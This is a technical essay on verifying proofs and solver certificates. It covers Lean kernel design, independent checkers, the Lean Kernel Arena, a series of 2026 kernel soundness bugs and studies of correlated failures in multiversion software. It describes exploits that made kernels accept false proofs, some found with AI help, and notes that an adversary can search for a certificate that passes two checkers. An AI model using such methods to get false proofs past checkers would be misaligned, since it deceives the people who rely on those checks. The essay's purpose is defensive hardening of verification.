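Suppose a model proposes "n ≥ 0" for the loop above, to prove that n never becomes negative. A verifier that treats Java's integers as unlimited, as in the midpoint example, accepts this. But n eventually reaches 2,147,483,646, and the next step wraps it round to −2,147,483,648. A second verifier that models Java's integer overflow rejects the invariant and can report that state. It would still accept "n is even", because wrapping round subtracts an even number. To catch the error, the second verifier needs the original program and the proposed invariant, not the formula that the first verifier produced.

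### What agreement is worth

Running a second solver of similar speed roughly doubles the solving time, while exact replay in Imandra raised the total time to more than five times the original. Validation can take much less time than solving again. On the correctness witnesses it settled, the validator Goblint averaged about 2.5 seconds of processor time, and UAutomizer averaged about 39 seconds.

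A second solver often gives no answer. Across the eight verifiers in NeuroCodeBench, 37% of runs timed out and 86% ended without a verdict.

When the second solver agrees, how much that agreement is worth depends on how often the solver also accepts false claims. ESBMC's 2022 version classified 78% of the safe programs as safe, but also 51% of the unsafe ones, so it was only about 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true claim as with a false one. The 2024 version accepted only 17% of the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones, so its agreement was rare but much stronger evidence. These comparisons assume that false claims another verifier has wrongly accepted are no harder to detect than those in the benchmark, so they probably overstate the value of agreement. Before relying on a second solver, an engineer can measure how often it accepts true and false claims on problems like her own,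 including some with planted violations.

When two solvers both answer UNSAT, their agreement also leaves nothing for a third person to inspect, whereas a Farkas certificate lets anyone repeat the arithmetic and a correctness witness at least records an invariant. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) required counterexamples to settle disagreements between tools, but still describes requiring proofs of UNSAT as a longer-term goal.

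## Checking proofs with a small trusted kernel

A third party can inspect a written-out proof, and the program that checks it can be much smaller than the one that found it. To find a proof, a prover has to pick a lemma from a large library at each step and decide what to substitute into it. The finished proof records those choices, so a checker only has to confirm that each lemma exists, that the substitution fits and that the stated result follows.

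If the kernel is correct, nobody has to trust the prover. Some kernels are tiny. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is a single file of about 500 lines, according to a comment on Hacker News. Lean's kernel is larger, although *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) states the core of Lean's type system in 13 rules. Inductive types, such as the natural numbers, need further rules.

### Two kinds of kernel

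HOL Light and Isabelle follow a design from the 1970s named after an early proof assistant, LCF. The kernel defines a data type for theorems, and other code can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions, each of which applies one rule of logic. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". If the second input is anything other than "A", the call fails. The system doesn't have to keep the proof steps once it has the theorem, and anyone who wants to repeat the proof runs the source file again.

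Lean and Rocq store a proof as a *term*, an expression in the same language as their programs. A proposition is a type, and a proof of it is a term of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the term's type and checks that it matches the statement. Lean can also write the term to a file so that a program written by someone else can check it.

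The LCF design relies on the type system of the programming language it is written in. Code that gets around that type system can forge a value of the theorem type without running the kernel's functions. Stored terms can avoid this problem because a second program can read them from scratch, but how it reads them matters a great deal.

### A three-line proof in the kernel

This theorem is a lightly edited version of one in Lean's own library:

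```
theorem add_succ (n m : Nat) :
    n + Nat.succ m = Nat.succ (n + m) :=
  rfl
```

`Nat.succ m` means m + 1, so the theorem states that n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The word `rfl` claims that both sides compute to the same thing. Before the kernel sees the proof, Lean expands it into a function that takes n and m and returns `Eq.refl (Nat.succ (n + m))`, where `Eq.refl a` is the basic proof that a = a. The kernel then does the following:

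1. It checks that the statement makes sense. Both sides are natural numbers, so the equation between them is a proposition.
2. It creates two fresh variables, n and m, of type `Nat`, and looks at the body of the function.
3. It works out what the body proves. `Eq.refl` applied to `Nat.succ (n + m)` proves `Nat.succ (n + m) = Nat.succ (n + m)`.
4. It compares this with the stated equation. The right-hand sides match. On the left, it has to decide whether `n + Nat.succ m` equals `Nat.succ (n + m)`. Lean defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + succ b = succ (a + b), and the second rule turns one expression into the other.

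The kernel accepts the proof. If the statement had been `n + Nat.succ m = n + m`, step 4 would have ended with `Nat.succ (n + m)` on one side and `n + m` on the other, and no rule would have made them match. The kernel would also reject `rfl` as a proof of `0 + n = n`, even though the statement is true, because addition is defined by recursion on the second number and neither rule applies when that number is an unknown `n`. This theorem needs a proof by induction.

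Most of a kernel's difficulty lies in step 4, because the proof leaves out the calculation and the kernel has to work out which definitions to unfold and in what order. Carneiro calls the worst-case running time "galactically large". Lean's comparison would run forever on some terms, so Lean4Lean, Carneiro's own checker, gives up after 1,000 nested calls. Giving up can make a checker reject a valid proof, but it doesn't make it accept an invalid one.

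Kernels also use shortcuts for speed, which add code that has to be correct. Adding a million to a number takes a million steps under the two rules above, so Lean's kernel has 15 built-in operations on natural numbers, including addition and multiplication, that use ordinary computer arithmetic.

### Proofs from SAT and SMT solvers

Solvers can write proofs too. A SAT solver works on *clauses*, which join variables or their negations with "or", and it looks for an assignment that makes every clause true. No assignment satisfies these four:

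1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A clause-based proof of UNSAT is a list of further clauses that ends with the empty clause, which no assignment can make true. Two lines are enough here, each with the numbers of the clauses it uses:

5. a (uses 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (uses 5, 3, 4)

To check line 5, a checker assumes that the new clause is false, so a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false. This contradiction shows that a must be true. The checker assumes nothing for line 6. Clause 5 makes a true and clause 3 then makes b true, so clause 4 is false.

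Solvers commonly write proofs in a format called DRAT, which lists the clauses without the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify them, so the checker has to find those earlier clauses itself. The LRAT format includes the numbers, which an untrusted program can add afterwards. Both formats also allow a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, as long as adding it can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

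A *verified checker* for such proofs comes with the same kind of guarantee as the Imandra checker for Marabou. For ordinary LRAT lines, it

- reads the original formula and numbers its clauses;
- assumes for each new clause that all its parts are false, then goes through the listed clauses in order;
- requires each listed clause to force exactly one new value, until one of them fails outright;
- drops clauses that the proof marks as no longer needed, which saves memory and can't create a false contradiction;
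- accepts only if it has derived the empty clause.

If line 5 had listed clauses 1 and 3, the checker would have rejected it, because clause 3 is already true when *a* is false and so doesn't force the value of any variable. The checker doesn't search for a list that would work, which is a large part of why it can be simple enough to verify.

An SMT solver combines this kind of reasoning with arithmetic and other theories. Suppose x ≥ 3, and either x ≤ 1 or x ≤ 2. The clause part of the solver treats the three comparisons as true-or-false variables and finds no conflict. The proof therefore needs two extra lemmas, one stating that x ≥ 3 rules out x ≤ 1 and the other that it rules out x ≤ 2. Farkas multipliers justify both, since adding 3 ≤ x to x ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ −2, and adding it to x ≤ 2 gives 0 ≤ −1. The clause rules then finish the proof.

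So an SMT checker needs separate rules for each theory, and more rules for the simplifications the solver makes before it starts solving. For case A, it would also need rules that bound a sine over an interval. Solvers write proofs in different formats, and some can mark steps as trusted when they lack a detailed justification. These steps are assumed, like Lean's `sorry`, so it's worth counting them before relying on the proof.

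Lean's `bv_decide` command, which proves facts about fixed-width integers, combines the two kinds of checking. It turns the claim into clauses, sends them to a SAT solver and runs a verified checker, written in Lean, on the resulting proof. The checker runs as compiled code, so the theorem depends on Lean's compiler, as with `native_decide`. The Lean Language Reference calls such specific uses of compiled code generally trustworthy but notes that external checkers can't repeat them because they have no access to the compiler.

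### A malformed number

Hanson (2026) posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 January in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. Unlike the later one from Trail of Bits, it was not exposed by the axiom listing, which showed only the standard axiom `propext`. It also passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, which both replay compiled proofs through the kernel.

As it compiled, Hanson's file ran code that built an object in memory labelled as a natural number but without the structure of one, then passed it to the kernel inside a definition. The kernel's built-in arithmetic was not designed for such an object. The kernel accepted both that the "number" was not at most some ordinary number N and that N was not less than it. These two claims contradict each other, which was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

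lean4checker and SafeVerify both start a new process, but that didn't help, because both load Lean's compiled `.olean` files. These files hold objects in nearly the form they have in memory. The malformed object therefore came back malformed, the same kernel code gave the same contradictory answers, and the replay succeeded.

Comparator rejected the proof. It first exports the proof as text and reads it back, which turned the malformed object into an ordinary ten-digit number. For any genuine number of that kind, one of the two claims is false, so the proof no longer passed the kernel.

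GasStationManager released a fix for SafeVerify about five and a half hours after the first message. SafeVerify was always meant to ban "unsafe" definitions, which can build such objects, but it checked for them after the replay. The replay skips unsafe definitions, so the check missed them. The new version checks for them before the replay.

The fix covers this case, but Henrik Böving, one of Comparator's developers, argued in Hanson's thread that the number was a distraction. An attacker could probably write an `.olean` file whose contents point to memory they shouldn't. The kernel also relies on a checksum-like value stored with each expression, and Böving was almost willing to bet that someone could forge one. In his view, the only consistent defence is not to load such files at all. Rebuilding every expression from text, through Lean's normal constructors, restores the guarantee that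 the kernel assumes.

GasStationManager agreed that Comparator's method was safer but still thought the kernel's behaviour looked like a bug. Böving replied that everyday Lean is designed for well-meaning users and takes shortcuts for speed, so separate checkers should handle hostile input. Whoever is right, a kernel's acceptance gives little reason to believe a proof if the proof's author could also write to the kernel's memory.

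### Checking an untrusted Lean proof

The procedure takes up where the audit for assumed steps left off. The reader starts with a reference file that contains the right statement.

1. **Build in a sandbox.** Compile the submission on a disposable machine, or with a tool that blocks network access and restricts which files the build can touch.
2. **Export.** Still inside the sandbox, write the theorem and everything it depends on to a text file. Lean's export tool, lean4export, uses a JSON-based format. Only this file leaves the sandbox.
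3. **Re-check in a separate process.** Outside the sandbox, a fresh program reads the text, rejects anything badly formed and rebuilds each expression. It compares the statement and the axioms with the reference, then passes every declaration to Lean's official kernel.
4. **Run another kernel.** Give the same text file to a kernel by different authors, in its own process and with as few permissions as possible. Record a crash or a timeout as "not re-checked".

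Comparator automates the first three steps. In January, Böving said that it would later support nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, and run it in a process with even fewer permissions. Users who haven't confirmed that their version does this can run nanoda on the exported file by hand.

Step 4 can easily be run on the wrong file. A kernel doesn't check whether a file contains the theorem the user wanted, so a file without that theorem can pass, as happened with lean4checker and the `apply?` bug. The second kernel should read exactly the file whose statement was compared in step 3, and a cryptographic hash is a simple way to confirm that the files match.

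The Language Reference lists what a user still has to trust after the first three steps: Lean's logic, the kernel's implementation of it, Comparator's own code, the sandbox and the statement in the reference file. A second kernel reduces the reliance on the first one's code, but not on the statement, which is where case B went wrong.

Not everyone needs this much protection. In the same thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked who apart from AI companies would care whether someone had gamed a Lean proof. He was more worried that opening a stranger's file might compromise a reviewer's computer, a risk that Step 1 also helps with. According to the Language Reference, the ordinary checks are enough for a colleague's honest proof. It recommends running lean4checker in automated builds as extra protection against bugs and simple attacks.

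### The Lean Kernel Arena

There are now many more kernels to choose from for a second check. Breitner (2026) started the *Lean Kernel Arena*, a public comparison of Lean proof checkers, in January. It had five checkers by late February and listed 36 entries on 28 November. The entries were written in languages including Haskell, COBOL and x86 assembly, though some are variants of the same program.

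Each entry receives exported text files. In the November results, 97 of these files contained invalid proofs, which a checker must reject, and 150 contained valid proofs, which it should accept. The Arena ranks entries first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, then by the time they take on Mathlib, and last by how many tests they decline. A crash or timeout counts as declining.

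Here are five of the entries:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs accepted (of 150) | Time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 150 | 63 s |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 148 | 16.0 min |
| Official kernel | C++ | 0 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 0 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 148 | 96 s |

Eleven checkers, including two versions of the official kernel, gave the expected answer on every valid and invalid test. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. rpylean, one of the fastest, accepted four, so speed does not indicate soundness. nanoda did not accept two valid proofs because it declined those tests, whereas Lean4Lean wrongly rejected seven.

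The times are in *virtual CPU time*. The Arena counts the instructions each program executes and divides by six billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable. These times don't reflect any gain from running on several processors at once. In Breitner's thread, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, said it is fast mainly because it has only one job, which allows simpler data structures.

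Exported proofs are large. Hanson counted 572 lines for the library's version of the three-line theorem above, because every part of every expression gets its own entry and the file must also include the definitions the theorem uses. The larger files in the Arena take minutes to check with the official kernel. The times below for the other two kernels are calculated from the published ratios, except those for Mathlib.

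| File | Size | Official kernel | nanoda | nano-lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's prelude | 3.6 MB | 0.38 s | 0.15 s | 0.03 s |
| Lean's standard library | 557 MB | 1.9 min | 58 s | 6 s |
| "navier-stokes-euler" | 1.5 GB | 11.2 min | 8.2 min | 16 s |
| CSLib, a computer science library | 2.3 GB | 9.4 min | 4.3 min | 23 s |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 16.0 min | 63 s |

Checking time depends on more than file size. The official kernel takes longer to check the 1.5-gigabyte file than CSLib, probably because the file's proofs leave more calculation to the kernel. In one of the Arena's speed tests, a file of only 111 kilobytes takes the official kernel 14 seconds and nano-lean about a thousandth of a second. Both accept it, so the difference presumably comes from which definitions they unfold first.

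Solver proofs can be far larger than any of these. In *Schur Number Five* (2018), Marijn Heule reported a two-petabyte clause-based proof, which a formally verified checker accepted. The proof is more than 300,000 times the size of the Mathlib file.

A perfect score shows that a checker avoids 97 particular mistakes. The tests are public, and developers use them to debug their checkers, so the score probably overstates how well a checker would handle an error nobody has thought of. According to Lean's website, having several kernels helps because disagreement between them exposes bugs "neither would catch alone". But in July 2026 the official kernel and nanoda both accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

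Disagreement between kernels doesn't always mean that one has a bug. Lean has no complete written specification for kernels, and Breitner noted that it was unclear whether outside checkers should copy every quirk of the official one. The Arena keeps 30 corner cases that don't count towards the score, because a kernel could reasonably accept or reject them. nano-lean accepts 11 of these that the official kernel rejects. When two kernels disagree about a real proof, an engineer can compare the declaration they disagree on with these cases before treating the proof as invalid.

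### Paulson's case against large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who co-created Isabelle, thinks that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel. The false Collatz disproof prompted him to make this case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog, Machine Logic. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Readers discussing the argument on Hacker News say that systems with stored proofs build recursive functions and inductive types into the kernel, where a mistake can make a false statement provable. Isabelle instead constructs these outside the kernel from simpler principles. This takes more work, but a mistake in the construction usually just makes it fail, because the small kernel still has to check every step.

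The argument for a larger kernel is that it makes storing proofs practical and can do computation itself. A stored proof can be sent to another checker, but it mustn't be absurdly long. HOL Light's kernel does almost no calculation, so the system has to justify each step of a calculation separately. That is tolerable when the system discards the steps afterwards, but much less so when it has to save them all to a file. Lean's kernel can evaluate a recursive function itself, so the proof only has to name the function and its input. Some users of Lean and Rocq also want their proofs to contain programs they can run.

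Other commenters disputed this. One pointed out that Isabelle can export programs without stored proofs, and doubted that anybody extracts programs from proof terms. Another noted that an LCF-style system doesn't throw proofs away, because anyone can rerun the source file. That is true, but a rerun uses the same system and executes all the proof-finding code in the file again.

Lean's history gives Paulson's side some support. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its release history. Lean 4 added fast arithmetic and built-in handling of structures and *nested* inductive types, such as a tree whose branches are a list of trees, and some soundness bugs came with these additions. Lean 3 had translated nested types into simpler ones before passing them to the kernel, but Lean 4 moved that work into the kernel for speed. According to the developers'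 account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the July bug was in the kernel's handling of nested types.

Stored proofs still have a clear practical advantage for someone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI model. The four-step procedure and the 36 Arena entries are possible only because Lean stores its proofs in full. It may be more useful to ask whether a system could store proofs and keep a much simpler kernel. One Hacker News commenter had wondered about this for a while, and thought such provers had existed but gone out of fashion decades ago.

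### How much of Lean4Lean is verified

Another way to gain confidence in a large kernel is to prove its code correct. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean itself to make such a proof possible. Lean4Lean checks all of Mathlib and its dependencies in 58.8 minutes on a laptop, compared with 44.5 minutes for the official kernel.

The proof first defines abstractly when a term has a given type, based on the 13 rules, and then shows that the program respects this definition. Carneiro has proved this for the main body of the checker, which relies on four functions that call one another. One works out a term's type, two simplify terms in slightly different ways, and one decides whether two terms are equal. For example, if the equality function returns "yes", the two terms are equal under the rules. A "no" doesn't guarantee that they are unequal, because the function may miss some true equalities.

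Several parts are unfinished:

- **Adding declarations.** The proof covers checking a term against a fixed collection of definitions and theorems. It doesn't yet cover the function that adds a new one to the collection, and a kernel is useless without that. Carneiro considers this the most significant gap.
- **Inductive types and structures.** The program handles them, but nobody has finished defining in the abstract theory what a correct inductive type should generate.
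- **Two properties of the type system.** One is that a term has essentially only one type. Carneiro published a proof of this in 2019 and later found an error in it. He still believes both properties, and the correctness proof needs them in some form.
- **An experimental algorithm** for comparing the levels of Lean's hierarchy of types.

The attempt has already exposed one soundness bug in Lean. Each expression has a small summary that records, among other things, whether it contains variables. Carneiro couldn't prove that the summary is always right, because it overflowed if an expression had about 16.8 million nested layers. Lean printed an error but continued with the value zero, which meant "no variables". The kernel could then treat an expression that depended on a variable as a constant, which makes it possible to prove that two different levels of the type hierarchy are equal, a contradiction.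 A test suite would probably not have included such an expression.

Lean's developers changed the code so that the program now crashes instead of continuing. Carneiro says this doesn't address every problem he identified. His proof still assumes something about the summary that is false of the definition as written, though no expression that would reveal this can arise in practice.

Lean4Lean closely follows the official C++ code, and the two share the data structure for expressions, so most bugs found in one are also in the other. This makes the proof more useful, but it also makes Lean4Lean a weaker choice for step 4 of the procedure, where a kernel with a different design is less likely to repeat the official kernel's mistakes.

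Even a finished proof would rest on further assumptions, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem Lean can't prove its own soundness without them unless it is inconsistent. Carneiro's earlier work showed that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. That result predates Lean 4, and he says it no longer applies directly because of nested inductive types and the new rule for structures, although later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes.

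## Errors shared by the verifier and its checker

In July 2026, two Lean kernels by different authors accepted the same false proof. Lean's developers have long cited independent checkers as a reason to trust it. According to Carneiro, the project advertised its several external verifiers and simpler foundations as protection against the soundness bugs that kept turning up in Coq (now Rocq). In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* still recommends cross-checking in such cases, on the grounds that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be in another.

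### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which remains open, states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean repository, produced with AI assistance, that claimed to refute the conjecture. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

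Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier fuzzed lean-zip, reduced the repository to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour. Their postmortem, which skybrian quotes, traces the false proof to two unrelated bugs.

The official kernel's bug concerned nested inductive types, which the kernel handles by generating an auxiliary type. Some types have a *phantom* parameter, which appears in the type's name but in none of its fields. The auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, so the kernel never checked the arguments supplied for them. An ill-typed argument there could lead to a proof of False. Ordinary Lean source code can't trigger the bug, because Lean's front end checks these arguments first. An attacker needs a program that sends the declaration straight to the kernel.

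nanoda did check that position. Its own bug concerned projections, which pick one field out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. A projection names the type of structure it reads from, and the older nanoda did not verify the name. The false proof therefore needed only one bad expression, placed where the official kernel never looked and of a kind that the older nanoda accepted.

Lean4Lean had the official kernel's bug too, because its handling of inductive types is a port of that kernel's code. Lean (2026) acknowledges in the notes for version 4.32.2 that Comparator gave no protection either. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory (Brossard, 2026), describes a false proof of 0 = 1 based on the same flaw. That proof also survived a replay with leanchecker, because the replay went through the same kernel and repeated its omission.

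Brossard concludes that independent re-checking was not enough against this flaw. But the developers conclude in their postmortem that a second kernel still works if users keep both kernels up to date, because the attack required two distinct bugs. The dates support the developers' view. The nanoda bug, which Jeremy Chen had reported, was fixed a few days before Kumar published and about a week before Gopinathan's report. Anyone who ran the current nanoda should have seen the proof fail on the first day.

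Sources also disagree about which version is required. Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, but Lean dates version 4.32.2, which contains it, to 28 July. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* also lists releases before 4.32.2 as vulnerable, along with the first release candidate of 4.33.0. Because of later bugs, 4.33.1 is a better minimum for anyone re-checking an old proof.

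Kumar believes the two bugs surfaced so close together by coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, a public bug report supplied half of what was needed to attack anyone slow to update. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models have recently become strong enough to find this kind of bug, so several were found at once.

### Which kernels each bug fooled

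The Collatz case was one of several that summer. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug a few days earlier with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). The table draws on those notes and the ones for 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026), 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026) and 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026). The dates show when each fix first appeared in a stable release.

| Fixed | Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
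|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Unbound variables allowed in one kind of definition (#14498) | Accepted false proofs | Not reported | Not reported |
| 28 July | Unchecked arguments in nested types (#14577) | Accepted false proofs | Free of this bug, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof through another | Affected |
| 10 August | Failure to recognise that some types may be propositions (#14613) | Accepted false proofs | Probably rejected them | Not reported |
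| 21 August | Equality answers that depended on earlier questions (#14806) | Accepted false proofs | Rejected them | Not reported |
| 21 August | Faulty test for propositions (#14807) | Accepted a false proof | Accepted it | Believed unaffected |
| 21 August | Overflowing reference count (#14838) | Accepted false proofs on machines with enough memory | Unaffected | Probably exposed |
| 21 August | Bugs in old versions of the arithmetic library GMP (#14833) | Could give wrong results in rare cases | Safe if it doesn't use GMP | Probably exposed |

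"Probably rejected them" is based on a general remark in the 4.33.0 notes that bugs which get past Comparator do so only if the user doesn't also run a checker such as nanoda. The two "probably exposed" entries are inferences from Lean4Lean being a Lean program, which means it runs on Lean's runtime and arithmetic. The 4.33.0 notes list two further soundness bugs that did not affect Comparator users, one in the module system and one involving clashing names.

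The most worrying error in the table is in the proposition test. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. The kernel must therefore stop anyone from extracting data from a proof, since two "equal" proofs could contain 0 and 1, and then 0 would equal 1. Before allowing a projection, the kernel tested whether the term was a proof by simplifying a type and looking at the result. If the simplification got stuck, the test returned "no" instead of rejecting the term as ill-formed, so the kernel skipped the safeguard. nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

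Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean doesn't have this bug. So only the port repeated the official kernel's mistake in July, and apparently only the separately written kernel did in August. Knowing which code was derived from which helps predict shared errors, but not reliably.

The second kernel, nanoda, rejected two exploits of the caching bug in the official kernel, both produced by an OpenAI agent. A kernel's equality test is incomplete, so it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. The official kernel stored confirmed equalities by grouping equal terms. Confirming the first two equalities put a and c in the same group, so the kernel then accepted that a equals c, which it would not have done earlier. A crafted input used this change to build an inconsistent *recursor*, the rule that the kernel generates for defining functions and doing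 induction on a type. A newer checker by Breitner, lean-inductive-models, also rejected both exploits.

The September fault reported by Trail of Bits let a short file pass as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, but it does not belong in the table because it was outside the kernel.

### Where shared errors come from

Copied code is the easiest cause of shared errors to trace. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* calls Lean4Lean "not really an independent implementation" because of copied code. Copying can also spread an error within a single program. When Lean's developers fixed the proposition test, another file in the same kernel still contained a copy of the old version, despite a comment there with instructions to use the shared function. That copy required a second fix (#14843).

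Programs with separate source code can still depend on the same libraries. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object in memory, and a 32-bit count could overflow and corrupt the object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove False. The attack didn't involve the kernel's logical rules, so rewriting them in Lean would not have helped, but kernels that didn't use the runtime were safe. GMP, which many programs use for very large whole numbers, is another shared dependency. Lean's portable Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2, and the developers moved to 6.3.0 because earlier versions contain bugs that can produce unsound results. They also capped the numbers the kernel will compute at 128 megabytes by default, to keep its arithmetic in a well-tested range.

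A different risk comes from a common input format. The Arena's kernels all read files from lean4export, so an error in the exporter reaches all of them. A file can also include conclusions that a kernel should work out for itself. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a file that supplies a false computation rule for the natural numbers. A kernel should construct the rule independently and compare it with the file's version. Until its author fixed it, nanoda checked the file's rule against that same rule and so accepted a proof of False. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a newer kernel, written from scratch, that derives this information itself instead of trusting the file's version.

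Authors can also misread the theory in the same way without copying anything. The bug in the proposition test may be an example, since "I can't tell" and "no" are easy to confuse, and even careful programmers could do so independently. But the release notes don't cover how nanoda got the bug, and its author may have followed the official kernel's logic. Lean has no complete written specification for kernels, so anyone writing a new kernel is likely to consult an existing one when the rules are unclear. If one AI model helps write several kernels, the same error about the theory could end up in all of them.

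Finally, the verifier and checker may receive the same wrong specification, as in case B. A fresh encoding of the problem is designed to avoid this error, which cannot be caught by running more kernels on the same specification.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If the programs fail independently, and each fails once in a thousand runs, a given pair should fail together once in a million runs.

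Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

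Most versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two versions to fail, and two inputs caused eight to fail. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 127 inputs with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

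The published counts also include pairs of versions, which correspond to a single verifier and a single checker. Averaged over all 351 pairs, both versions failed on about 13 inputs in a million, about 36 times the 0.36 in a million expected if versions failed independently.

Later analysis with Susan Brilliant found that programs sometimes failed together because their programmers had made the same logical error. In other cases the programmers had made different errors in code that handled the same difficult inputs. The Collatz proof resembles the second kind of failure, except that somebody deliberately built the proof to trigger both errors.

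Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the experiment used small programs, and that a more rigorous development process with better testing would have removed many of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never claimed that their result alone should decide whether the technique was worth using.

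The criticism concerns the size of the effect. A stricter process might have reduced the factor of 36, but someone would have to show that it brings the factor down to 1 to restore the assumption of independence. Voting still helped a great deal, though far less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. By the same counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single version.

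### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained how programs written by teams that had no contact can still fail on the same inputs. Their model uses a difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program written to the specification fails on input x.

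1. A single program, run on a random input X, fails with probability p = E[θ(X)], the average difficulty.
2. On one particular input x, two programs written separately fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. Averaging over the inputs gives the joint failure probability, E[θ(X)²]. The variance of θ is E[θ(X)²] − p², so

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

A variance can't be negative, so joint failure is at least as likely as independence predicts, and exactly as likely only if every input is equally difficult.

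Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause a program to fail with probability 0.1 and the rest never cause a failure. A program then fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability 10⁻⁶, but the actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Nearly all of this comes from the variance in failure probability across inputs, which is 0.000099.

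Suppose a verifier and its checker each wrongly accept an invalid certificate with probability 10⁻³, and both accept the same one with probability 10⁻⁴. An invalid certificate that the verifier has accepted is almost certainly one that is hard for both programs to reject, so the checker also accepts it with probability 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻³ = 0.1. The checker therefore catches 90% of the verifier's false acceptances, whereas it would catch 99.9% if the two programs' errors were independent.

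The model describes an average over all the programs people might have written, so a particular pair of programs may do better or worse. The model also assumes that the programmers never influence one another, so a port like Lean4Lean can do worse than the formula predicts.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to two programs built by deliberately different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the same steps give

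P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard for each method, which again fails on them with probability 0.1. The result depends on how much the two sets of hard inputs overlap.

| Overlap between the hard inputs | Share of inputs hard for both | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same inputs | 1% | 10⁻⁴ |
| Half in common | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
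| Unrelated | 0.01% | 10⁻⁶ |
| None in common | 0 | 0 |

This is a reason to choose a checker that tends to err on different certificates than the verifier does, even if the checker is no more reliable overall. In the earlier sum-of-squares example, a second solver with the same tolerance would probably also miss the slightly negative eigenvalue, while an exact rational check finds it easily.

If method B fails far more often than method A on the inputs that are hard for A, a second program from method A would catch more errors than one from method B. The model guarantees only that a mixed pair does no worse on average than two programs from the method whose programs more often fail together.

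### When somebody chooses the input

These formulas all average over a distribution of inputs. That is reasonable for a missile program that receives radar data, or for certificates from a learner whose mistakes are unrelated to the checker's bugs. It doesn't work when an adversary chooses the certificates, because the adversary needs only one invalid certificate that both programs accept.

If a verifier and its checker wrongly accept the same one in 10,000 invalid certificates, a random invalid certificate has a 0.01% chance of passing both. An attacker who generates 50,000 of them and tries each on private copies of the two programs has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that passes. The recipient sees only the certificate that worked, which two independent programs appear to confirm. An attacker who reads the source code may need far fewer attempts.

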